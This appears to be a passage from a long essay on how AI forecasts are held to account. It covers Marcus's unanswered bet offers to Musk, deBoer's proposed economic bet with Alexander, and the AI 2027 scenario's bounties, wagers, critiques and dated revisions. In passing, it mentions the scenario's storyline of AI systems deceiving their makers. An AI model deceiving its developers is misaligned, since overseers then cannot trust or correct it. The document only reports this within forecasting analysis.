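At the end of May 2022, Musk said on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. According to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the sum, other experts raised the total to $500,000, and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Musk did not reply.

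The terms of the bet Musk ignored were fairly generous to him. He would have won if AI could do three of five tasks, one of which was to cook in a stranger's kitchen. The other four, which involved films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs, reappear in the list that Marcus and Brundage later agreed on. AI systems can probably now manage the tasks involving films, novels and proofs, so Musk would be the favourite to win, with three years left before the deadline.

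In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says AI has solved "approximately zero" of Brundage's ten tasks, a claim that is hard to defend for the tasks involving novels or proofs. A forecaster who expected his opponent to score the result this strictly might reasonably want a judge before accepting a bet.

In April 2024 Musk went further, guessing in a live conversation on X that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive "probably around the end of next year". He also expected AI to exceed all humans combined within about five years. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises* quotes him explaining that he meant all humans working together and using computers. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered Musk $1 million against the first forecast, and that an investor named Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million.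 Musk again did not respond, and his staff did not answer when the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Days later, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus admitted that he would have refused too in Musk's place. He took Musk to mean that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, Marcus and Hankejh could win by finding just one thing that the best humans could do and AI could not. The money on offer had grown twentyfold since 2022, but Musk's chance of winning had become tiny. Musk had also hedged his forecast with "my guess" and "probably". Someone who thinks it 60% likely that AI will be "smarter" than people in some loose sense can honestly refuse an even bet on the strictest version of the claim.

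On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote on X that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year". Marcus offered another $1 million bet and again got no reply. Marcus complains that Musk moved the date from 2025 to 2027 without saying so. The new forecast differs slightly, since it leaves out physical work but requires superhuman performance at everything else. But Musk would hardly need to predict this for 2027 if AI had already become smarter than any human in 2025, and he doesn't mention the earlier date in his post.

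The 2026 offer was also the fairest test of a forecast. Musk had dropped his earlier hedges and written "anything", so a bet that he would lose on a single counterexample matched his claim. His silence is therefore more significant than it was in 2024.

It still doesn't count for much, because the sum is so small for Musk. To someone with $500 billion, $1 million is what 20 cents is to someone with $100,000. Wadhwa and Marcus conceded in 2022 that even half a million was "chump change" for him, and said they wanted him to stand by his claims. If he had accepted, he would mainly have risked a public defeat on a known date, for the chance to beat a critic he could ignore without losing anything.

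Marcus blames journalists for the fact that Musk faces no consequences. He says that technology reporters repeat Musk's dates, whereas political reporters would look up the previous ones and ask who gains from them. An interviewer could read the 2024 forecast aloud and ask what happened to it, which, unlike a bet, doesn't require Musk to agree to any terms.

### deBoer's offer to Alexander

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would stay "normal" for three years. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had put his name to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. DeBoer said he chose economic statistics because terms like AGI have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*).

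deBoer defined "normal" by seventeen conditions, all of which had to be true on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the full list. Manifold is a website where people trade on forecasts with play money, and its users also priced each condition separately in *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. The table gives the price of the weakest condition in each group.

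| Kind of condition | Number | Examples of what had to hold | Chance of the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 3 | Unemployment no higher than 18%; no occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |
| Growth and productivity | 2 | Real GDP no more than 30% down or 35% up; productivity up no more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years | 78% |
| Prices and shares | 2 | Inflation averages between −2% and 18%; the S&P 500 is no more than 60% down or 225% up | 87% |
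| Companies | 2 | The five largest make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 88% |
| White-collar work | 4 | Employment in professional and business services falls no more than 35%; graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school | 85% |
| Inequality | 4 | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |

Each limit looks absurdly generous to deBoer. But he had to be right about all seventeen, and Alexander needed only one of them to fail. deBoer's chance of winning therefore could not exceed his chance on the weakest condition:

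P(all hold) ≤ the smallest of P₁, P₂, …, P₁₇

At Manifold's prices, that caps his chances at 71%. How far below that they are depends on how the conditions are related. If seventeen conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance, all of them would hold about 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷), or 8% at Manifold's actual prices. But traders in the market on the whole set gave him 60%.

The obvious explanation is that the conditions tend to hold or fail together. If AI replaced half of all office workers by 2029, it would probably break the limits on unemployment, white-collar jobs and inequality. If no such change happened, most of the limits would hold. These prices imply about an 85% chance that the other sixteen conditions all hold if no occupational category loses half its jobs. If the conditions were independent, that chance would be only 12%.

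The conditions could also be independent. If each of the other sixteen had a 99% chance, instead of the 85% or 90% that traders gave it, the whole set would still come out at 60%. Traders have little reason to push a price from 92% to 99%, because they would tie up their play money until 2029 for a tiny return. One trader thought that every condition except the one on occupations had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence of strong links between the conditions only if the individual prices are reliable.

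The condition on occupations is the weakest, mainly because deBoer worded it loosely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into about twenty broad groups and into hundreds of narrow occupations, and he didn't say which he meant by "category". One trader pointed to interpreters and translators, a small occupation that AI might shrink quickly. If it did, deBoer would lose the bet even though almost everyone would call the economy normal. In *zeshen's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition but this one.

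The opposite mistake is also possible, because deBoer could still win if output and productivity both grew by 6% a year, about three times the usual rate for output. Productivity would then be 19% higher after three years. Moll and Imas expect slower growth than that from AI. As another trader complained, a result just inside deBoer's limits would support Alexander's view of AI and still pay deBoer.

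### Alexander's counter-offer

Alexander declined the bet but said he was "game" to make the same one for 2036. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply, in which he gave his median for AGI as "more like early 2030s" and added that AGI might then need a few years to affect the economy so deeply.

This is consistent with what he has published since. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 25% chance of then taking less than three years to do half of all knowledge work, which implies only a few percent chance of that happening by early 2029. He could also have thought economic upheaval by 2029 quite likely and still declined. Assuming that both men staked $5,000, he would have expected to lose money if he put the chance of at least one condition failing below 50%. A person who agreed with Manifold's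 traders would have given Alexander a 40% chance of winning and an expected loss of $1,000.

deBoer took the reply as a retreat. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave that month, he called it motte-and-bailey rhetoric, which means making a bold claim and then falling back on a safer one under pressure. The bold claim he had in mind was that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years, and he attributed it to Dario Amodei. The charge of retreating works only if one person makes both claims. deBoer had some excuse for lumping Alexander in with the boldest forecasters, because *AI 2027* was faster than Alexander's own median. But a better target was available. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said that same February that most white-collar tasks would be "fully automated by an AI within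 the next 12 to 18 months". A bet running to 2029 would have given Suleyman's forecast an extra year and a half to come true.

deBoer had a much better objection to the counter-offer, which is that "the same bet for 2036" would not be the same bet. He had chosen limits to fit three years. Growth of 10.5% a year would be needed to push GDP up 35% by 2029, but growth of only 3.1% a year would do it by 2036. At the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, GDP would be up by roughly 50–60%, and deBoer would lose to a forecast made by sceptics of explosive growth. The two men would have had to redraw most of the list, and they don't seem to have tried.

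deBoer's own position also needs explaining. He told his interviewers that AI would not fundamentally remake human life, and he put no three-year limit on that. If failing to take a bet shows that a man doubts his own forecast, then deBoer's failure to agree terms for 2036 counts against him as well.

### How much a refusal should change an onlooker's mind

What an onlooker can learn from a refusal depends on how likely the forecaster was to accept if he was sincere. Let s be the onlooker's initial confidence that he is, a the chance that he would accept if sincere, and b the chance that he would accept if not. After a refusal, her confidence should be

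s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

Marcus reported in 2024 that a reader had set up a prediction market on whether Musk would take the bet, and that 93% thought he would not. Suppose an onlooker starts out 50% sure that Musk believes his forecast. Even if the remaining 7% assumes he would accept only if he were sincere, his chance of accepting would be just 14% if sincere (a) and zero if not (b). His silence should then lower her confidence only from 50% to 46%, because a refusal was already so likely.

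Refusing a bet reveals more about a person's beliefs if that person bets regularly. If someone accepts 80% of bets on claims he believes and 10% of bets on claims he doesn't, one refusal lowers an observer's confidence that he believes the claim from 50% to 18%. A refusal from someone who never bets reveals nothing, because he would refuse whether or not he believed the claim.

The formula leaves out why someone refuses. Each of the usual reasons would show up differently in what the person does next.

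| Reason for refusing | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The terms miss the claim | He proposes other terms, and accepts when the challenger adopts them |
| The odds are poor | He names odds that he would take, and they fit the probability he states elsewhere |
| The sum is trivial to him | He accepts when the loser must also do something that hurts, such as publish an admission |
| He finds betting distasteful, or the law forbids it | He refuses bets on other subjects too, but will publish a dated probability or let the loser pay a charity |
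| He believes the claim less than he says | He refuses terms that he wrote himself, or will bet only at odds far below his stated confidence |

Kokotajlo also gave the reason that money would be nearly worthless to him in the outcome he was predicting. Offering him a different kind of stake would test this, and he proposed one himself.

Alexander's reply fits the first row, because he said that the date was wrong for his forecast and offered another. Musk's silence fits every row, as well as the possibility that he never saw the offers, though the press attention makes that unlikely. A refusal begins to show that the belief is weaker than the forecaster claims only after a challenger has removed the innocent reasons for refusing.

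The simplest first step is to offer better odds. Marcus could offer $1 million against $100,000, as Brundage did when he gave Marcus ten to one in a smaller bet. Musk would then expect to gain even if he thought his 2026 forecast only 10% likely, and he could no longer plausibly cite poor odds as a reason to refuse. Marcus should be happy to make this offer if he is as confident as he sounds. With a 1% chance of losing, he would still expect to make $89,000.

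An ignored offer is weak evidence about the challenger too. Marcus was among the 93% who expected Musk not to accept. Offering $1 million carried little financial risk when Musk was almost certain not to take it, so the size of the offer is weaker evidence of Marcus's confidence than his $2,000 bet with Brundage.

### Whether a sincere believer would already own the shares

Some sceptics ask about the forecaster's finances instead of betting. They say that someone who really expects AI to transform the economy should already have bought AI shares or borrowed heavily. Tyler Cowen, who thinks people's investments are their real bets, has challenged those who worry about AI to make forecasts that an investor could use.

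Yglesias replies that people who worry about AI safety have been investing according to their beliefs for years. Those he knows told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and he did well out of it. They also told him to get a job at Anthropic and collect its stock, which he didn't do. He says they believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that it might kill everyone. The first belief matters far more to an investor. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may well buy the same shares as someone who puts it at 85%, so you can't tell from their portfolios which of them is more afraid.

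Portfolios also don't reliably separate believers in transformation from sceptics. Anyone with a pension in an index fund owns Nvidia, whatever they think of AI. A translator who doubts the forecasts might buy AI shares as insurance, because they would probably rise if AI did take her work. And a believer has a reason to buy only if he expects AI companies to do better than their share prices already reflect. If other investors are as optimistic as he is, he can sincerely expect a transformed economy and still not think the shares are underpriced.

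Heavy borrowing would be more convincing, since a sceptic would rarely risk it, but many sincere believers would not risk it either. Suppose a believer has $100,000, borrows another $200,000 and puts it all into AI shares. If the shares fall by a third, she loses everything, and that can easily happen years before the AI she correctly predicted arrives. The later her median date, the more such falls she has to survive. Colbourn wanted to borrow because of his forecast but could not get a bank loan.

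Musk passes the portfolio test better than almost anyone, because much of his wealth is in companies that investors value for their work on AI and robots. Marcus cites the same holdings as a reason to distrust him, saying that Musk's forecasts always err in the direction that raises his share prices. The holdings can be evidence that Musk believes his forecasts and also a motive to exaggerate them, because shares can rise as soon as other people believe that the AI will arrive. A bet on AI by the end of 2027 would not give him the same motive, since it pays only if the AI exists by then.

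For the same reason, Musk would not prove much by accepting Marcus's offer. If the publicity added a thousandth of one percent to a $500 billion fortune, he would gain $5 million, five times what he could lose on the bet.

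## AI 2027: a forecast with bounties, bets and published revisions

Musk moved his date from 2025 to 2027 without mentioning the old one. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, keep a public list of changes to their dates going back to 2018. Critics, bettors and the forecasters themselves have checked the group's scenario *AI 2027* against events, so it shows how well public argument can hold a forecaster to account.

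### What the group published

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a story of the next few years told in dated instalments. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027. Its AI systems then take over the research that produces better AI systems, creating a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. By the end of the year, the systems far surpass people. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down.

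The five authors wanted to avoid vagueness, so they included many figures that anyone could check later, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and the size of training runs. They also forecast that 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll.

Kokotajlo's reputation rested on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the scenario's accuracy but lists some errors. He expected US chip export restrictions in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

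### How the most likely year became "the prediction"

When Kokotajlo started writing AI 2027, his median year for AGI was 2027. In February 2025 Lifland, a co-author, and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him that AI would need extra time to get from high benchmark scores to real work, and his median moved to 2028. At publication, 2027 was still his mode, the single year he thought most likely. The group considered setting the whole story a year later but decided that this would take too long and change little, so they kept "2027" in the title and explained the difference in a footnote.

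A forecast's median date can be later than its mode because many different things can cause delay. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives the example of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each with a hypothetical 30% chance of happening. None is likely enough on its own to belong in a story about the most likely course of events, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens.

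The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would probably come next. One reader argued that this method can produce a date that is too early even as a mode. Suppose AI has to pass through five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 12. A writer who always picks the likelier duration gets a total of 15 months, which has only an 8% chance. The most likely total, which is also the median, is 33 months, with two stages delayed. The reader was answering a member of the group who had said that most of their modes were around 2027 or 2028. If the member found those dates by the same method, their true modes may have been later.

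In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vaguer story is more likely to come true, but that a detailed one gives readers specific hypotheses to examine.

Most readers missed the footnote. In November 2025 the group added a note to the top of the scenario saying that 2027 had been the modal (most likely) year and that their medians were later. Two months later several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, one under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors in this coverage. The articles had compared Kokotajlo's old modal year with a date from a new computer model, as if both were the same kind of forecast. That date was also based on Lifland's assumptions, which the model's website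 displayed by default, and Lifland's timelines were longer than Kokotajlo's.

Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a large change but a smaller one than newspapers had reported. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The title also caused much of the misunderstanding, since few people would expect a scenario called *AI 2027* to come from someone who thought AGI would probably arrive later.

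### Bounties and bets

According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offered to pay critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

A bounty can reward a good argument from someone who has no opinion about the date, and the critic risks only time. However, the authors decide whether they have made an error or changed their minds, whereas bettors can appoint a neutral judge. The sums were also small. A $100 bounty is very little pay for a week spent checking the model's code, so critics presumably did it mainly out of interest or for the attention.

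The group also invited sceptics to bet, and within weeks it had confirmed two wagers.

| | Diego Basch | Jan Kulveit |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptic's claim | AI will not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028 | *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, as of April 2028 |
| The group stakes | $100 | $100 |
| The sceptic stakes | $100 | $800 |
| Break-even probability for the group | 50% | 11% |
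| Judge | Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel | Some subset of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems at the time |

The group defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the work of the best programmers at a leading AI company, but faster and more cheaply. Basch's bet is a clear test of a date near the one in the scenario, but the authors disagreed about the date. Lifland's median for this milestone was 2030, so by his own estimate the group was more likely to lose the bet than win it.

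Kulveit's bet has unusual odds. It is worthwhile for him only if he is at least 89% sure that the new scenario will do worse than the old one, and for the group if it sees at least an 11% chance of doing as well. In its announcement, the group called the odds "criminal" and joked that it was giving money away to Kulveit. Taken literally, those remarks put the chance of *AI 2027* matching Kokotajlo's earlier post below one in nine. That is a humble view of a forecast whose stated goal was predictive accuracy, though the earlier post had set a high standard.

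If the scenario proves accurate, Kulveit will owe the $800 after superintelligence has arrived, when Kokotajlo expects money to be nearly worthless to him. If a dollar then had a tenth of its present value, the group's break-even probability would rise from 11% to 56%. Because the stakes are small, making money was probably not the purpose of the bet.

Many more people offered bets. The group complained that most of the offers were essentially bets on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, and said it could bet on that only so many times before it got boring. For example, a reader commenting on *AI 2027*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the scenario, offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

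Repeating a bet on the same question adds little information. If ten people each bet $100 against an intelligence explosion by 2028, all ten bets are won or lost together, and an onlooker learns no more from the result than from a single bet. The result also doesn't test the rest of the story, such as whether China steals the AI, the public turns against it, or the AI deceives its makers.

The group wanted conditional bets instead, of the form "if there is an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, X will happen". If the condition fails, both sides get their money back. Someone who thinks an explosion very unlikely can still have firm views about what would follow one, and a conditional bet tests those views separately. The drawback is that if an explosion by 2028 has a 30% chance, the bets have a 70% chance of being void. They would also pay out only after an explosion, when the group's members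 would have the least use for the money.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most damaging technical criticism concerned the model behind the dates. The model relied partly on the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people need for programming tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate. The time horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady pace, but in the model it could also grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

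If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it, then n doublings take

T(n) = D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If q is below 1, this never exceeds D/(1 − q). If D is six months and q is 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 60 months.

Peter Johnson, a critic who first wrote on Reddit, pointed out that the starting point hardly matters on such a curve, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The table shows how long it takes to reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), using the same invented values for D and q.

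| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 56 months | 38 months |
| About a second | 116 months | 52 months |
| About a millisecond | 176 months | 57 months |

If the AI starts out a million times worse, the result arrives ten years later on the ordinary exponential curve but less than two years later on the faster one. A forecast so insensitive to evidence about present systems depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

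The group conceded that it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made clear how heavily it affected the results. But it defended the idea that later doublings could well be easier, since an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes over a month may need few new skills to work for a year. This argument wouldn't apply to a sloth, and the group said nobody should run the curve from such a starting point. It also said it had relied more on a second method, which estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks and then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work.

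A second critic went through the code and got further concessions. The group admitted that a graph it had promoted on social media did not show a typical run of its model. It also dropped one of its arguments for the faster curve and agreed that the second method might be better without the set of research tasks. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers. The group replaced the model at the end of the year.

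The project's forecasters disagreed from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the others expected.

### Whether research can speed up 250 times

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, disputed the scenario's account of what happens after programming is automated. The group estimated that people working without AI's help would need about a hundred years to get from there to superintelligence, but in the scenario it takes about a year. Newman put the required speed-up at 250 times. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which says that if a share f of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can speed up by at most a factor of 1/f. A 250-fold speed-up is possible only if no more than 0.4% of the work stays at its old pace. Newman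 thought it was common sense that at least one bottleneck would remain.

The group endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Once AI systems are better than the best human researchers at everything, no task is left that only people can do, so Newman's argument needs a different bottleneck. Greenblatt thought the serious candidate was computing power, because researchers need chips to run experiments and AI can't get more chips just by thinking. He guessed that researchers with superhuman judgement could get more than 100 times as much out of the same chips. He extrapolated that figure from the gap between average and excellent human researchers, and admitted that the extrapolation looked quite aggressive.

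The two men had at least established that they disagree about whether better judgement can make up for a shortage of chips, which no benchmark score from 2025 or 2026 could settle. If better judgement can't, the last nine months of the scenario will take years, even if every date up to early 2027 is right.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their figures for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but they considered this a worse measure.

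Some of the predictions were clearly wrong. AI 2027 predicted that the best AI system would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, barely above the starting point of 72%. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Most of the story's qualitative claims held up, including the claim that coding agents would impress people in demonstrations but often fail in practice.

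The flawed graph made one result hard to interpret. METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace on the graph the group had shown the public, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model. Someone could honestly cite either figure. The public graph seems the fairer standard for judging what the group told people, and the model run is a better test of the reasoning behind it.

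In the scenario, AI progresses from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two men expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review of the mid-2025 predictions, sounded much more favourable. It called them "substantially vindicated" and put reality about one month behind. But the scenario was only five months old at the end of August 2025, so if events due by then took until the end of September, progress ran at five sixths of the predicted pace, or 83%. The review was therefore fairly close to the forecasters' own assessment, and differed mainly in giving the delay in months rather than as a proportion.

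AI 2027 raised its own estimate to 70–90% in August 2026. Part of that rise came from a disclosed change of method. The new calculation leaves out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been a clear miss. An assessment of the whole scenario should still count the misses.

They also reported that the predictions for mid-2026 had been less accurate than those in the section before. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects under state control. They doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the scenario's OpenBrain, since neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though both might do better if judged only on protecting their models from theft. Their largest numerical error was about public opinion. The share of Americans naming AI in the Gallup poll had not risen. They thought people were plainly paying more attention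 to AI, and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure. In 2025 they had defended the low figure of 4% by noting that the poll is hard to move and that only 1% named climate change.

Somewhat overestimating the speed of AI progress was an uncommon mistake in this period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public over 18 months and found that most had expected too little progress.

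### The revisions in order

Kokotajlo's timelines had been getting shorter for years before the AI 2027 scenario. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 when he joined OpenAI in 2022. The table gives his later forecasts.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
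|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: the first timelines model gave earlier dates than his own |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: no great leap in the year's progress. Lifland: corrections to the model, and programmers slowed by AI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events running behind the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
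| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments for what it leaves out |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Coding agents improving faster than expected |

In August 2025 Kokotajlo endorsed the reasoning in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), where Greenblatt noted that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days or so, compared with about 210 historically. Progress was faster than before, but without the very large jumps that bigger training runs might have produced.

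In April 2026 the forecast dates, which had been moving later, began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focused on the "automated coder", a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

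Their reasons included an improved version of METR's measurements and new models that continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change reflects his judgement of how capable an automated coder must be, rather than measured progress. At four months per doubling, it alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third or more of the total shift.

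The next revision came in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added two methods that did not depend on time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version of the uplift method, the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, which gives

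5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

and so an arrival in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, with reasons to think this too low. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives 2030.

Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder was now November 2027, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and became a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three himself. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit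 their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while doing so.

The August post also redefined the forecasts to apply only if AI developed as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but some authors had been assuming there would be none. The new definition is clearer and easier to model but harder to test, because a missed date no longer counts against the forecast if governments or companies slow AI down.

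The largest revision followed on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). That put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August, Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

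All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

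METR's estimate was uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the true figure were 1.3 and the share stayed at 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and the case for such a large revision would mostly disappear. But several of the group's simpler extrapolations also gave dates in 2027 or the first half of 2028, and other forecasters revised their forecasts in the same direction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called the case for shorter timelines "pretty clear". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

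### The exchange with Narayanan and Kapoor

Most of these critics accepted the scenario's basic picture but disputed its speed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected the picture itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month as *AI 2027*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They saw inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to change how they work as separate steps, and expected the last to take decades. They also thought people could keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits and security rules.

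The AI Futures Project answered in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier inventions, and that slow public adoption would not stop AI companies from using their own systems for research. In AI 2027, the decisive events take place inside one company before most of the economy has changed, so evidence about how slowly hospitals or banks adopt new software has little bearing on the scenario.

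That November, members of the two groups published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk about their points of agreement. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists (roughly, AI that could take over people's cognitive work in general). They agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon. Both groups thought that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, that it might still fail at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, because nobody has solved the problem of making it reliably do what people intend. They wanted companies to be more open about what they build, and governments to learn to detect an intelligence explosion that a company is keeping secret.

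Neither group had to give up its forecast to sign the joint essay. The first two points are conditional, like the bets the AI Futures Project had wanted, and they show that the groups seemed to clash largely because they were describing different periods. The groups still disagree about whether strong AGI is near and how quickly it would change things. The essay sets no deadline by which either group would have to admit it was wrong.

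### Honest updating and moving the date

The general press held revision against the authors. When they pushed their dates back in the winter of 2025–26, newspapers portrayed a prophet postponing doomsday, and readers who thought 2027 was the original median had reason to agree. The evidence for this is a handful of headlines, and nobody seems to have measured what readers concluded. Mowshowitz, who follows forecasts closely, made nearly the opposite complaint in November 2026. He thought many forecasters, including this group, were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

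A forecaster can keep pushing back her date for AGI in good faith. Suppose she believes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and her median forecast is five years away. If a year passes without AGI, her median is still five years away, so the date has moved back by a year even though she has not changed her mind.

The probability she gives to a *fixed* date is a better check. She starts with a 50% chance of arrival within the five years. After one empty year, this should fall to 43%. But there was also a 13% chance that AGI would arrive in that first year, which would have raised it to 100%, and the two possibilities average out:

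0.13 × 100% + 0.87 × 43% ≈ 50%

An honest forecaster can't predict whether her probability for a fixed date will rise or fall. If it moves in the same direction revision after revision, she is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence or holding something back.

By this test, Kokotajlo's record is mixed. In the nine months after publication, his median moved later in several steps, by more than two years in total, which is far more than the passage of time explains. An attentive follower might have guessed in August 2025 that the next change would also be later. But the median then moved earlier. In January 2025 he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That probability fell during 2025, and the group's range for something very similar is now 35–65%. A forecaster who only wanted to protect his reputation would have been safer leaving the date in the 2030s, because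 no one could have checked it for years.

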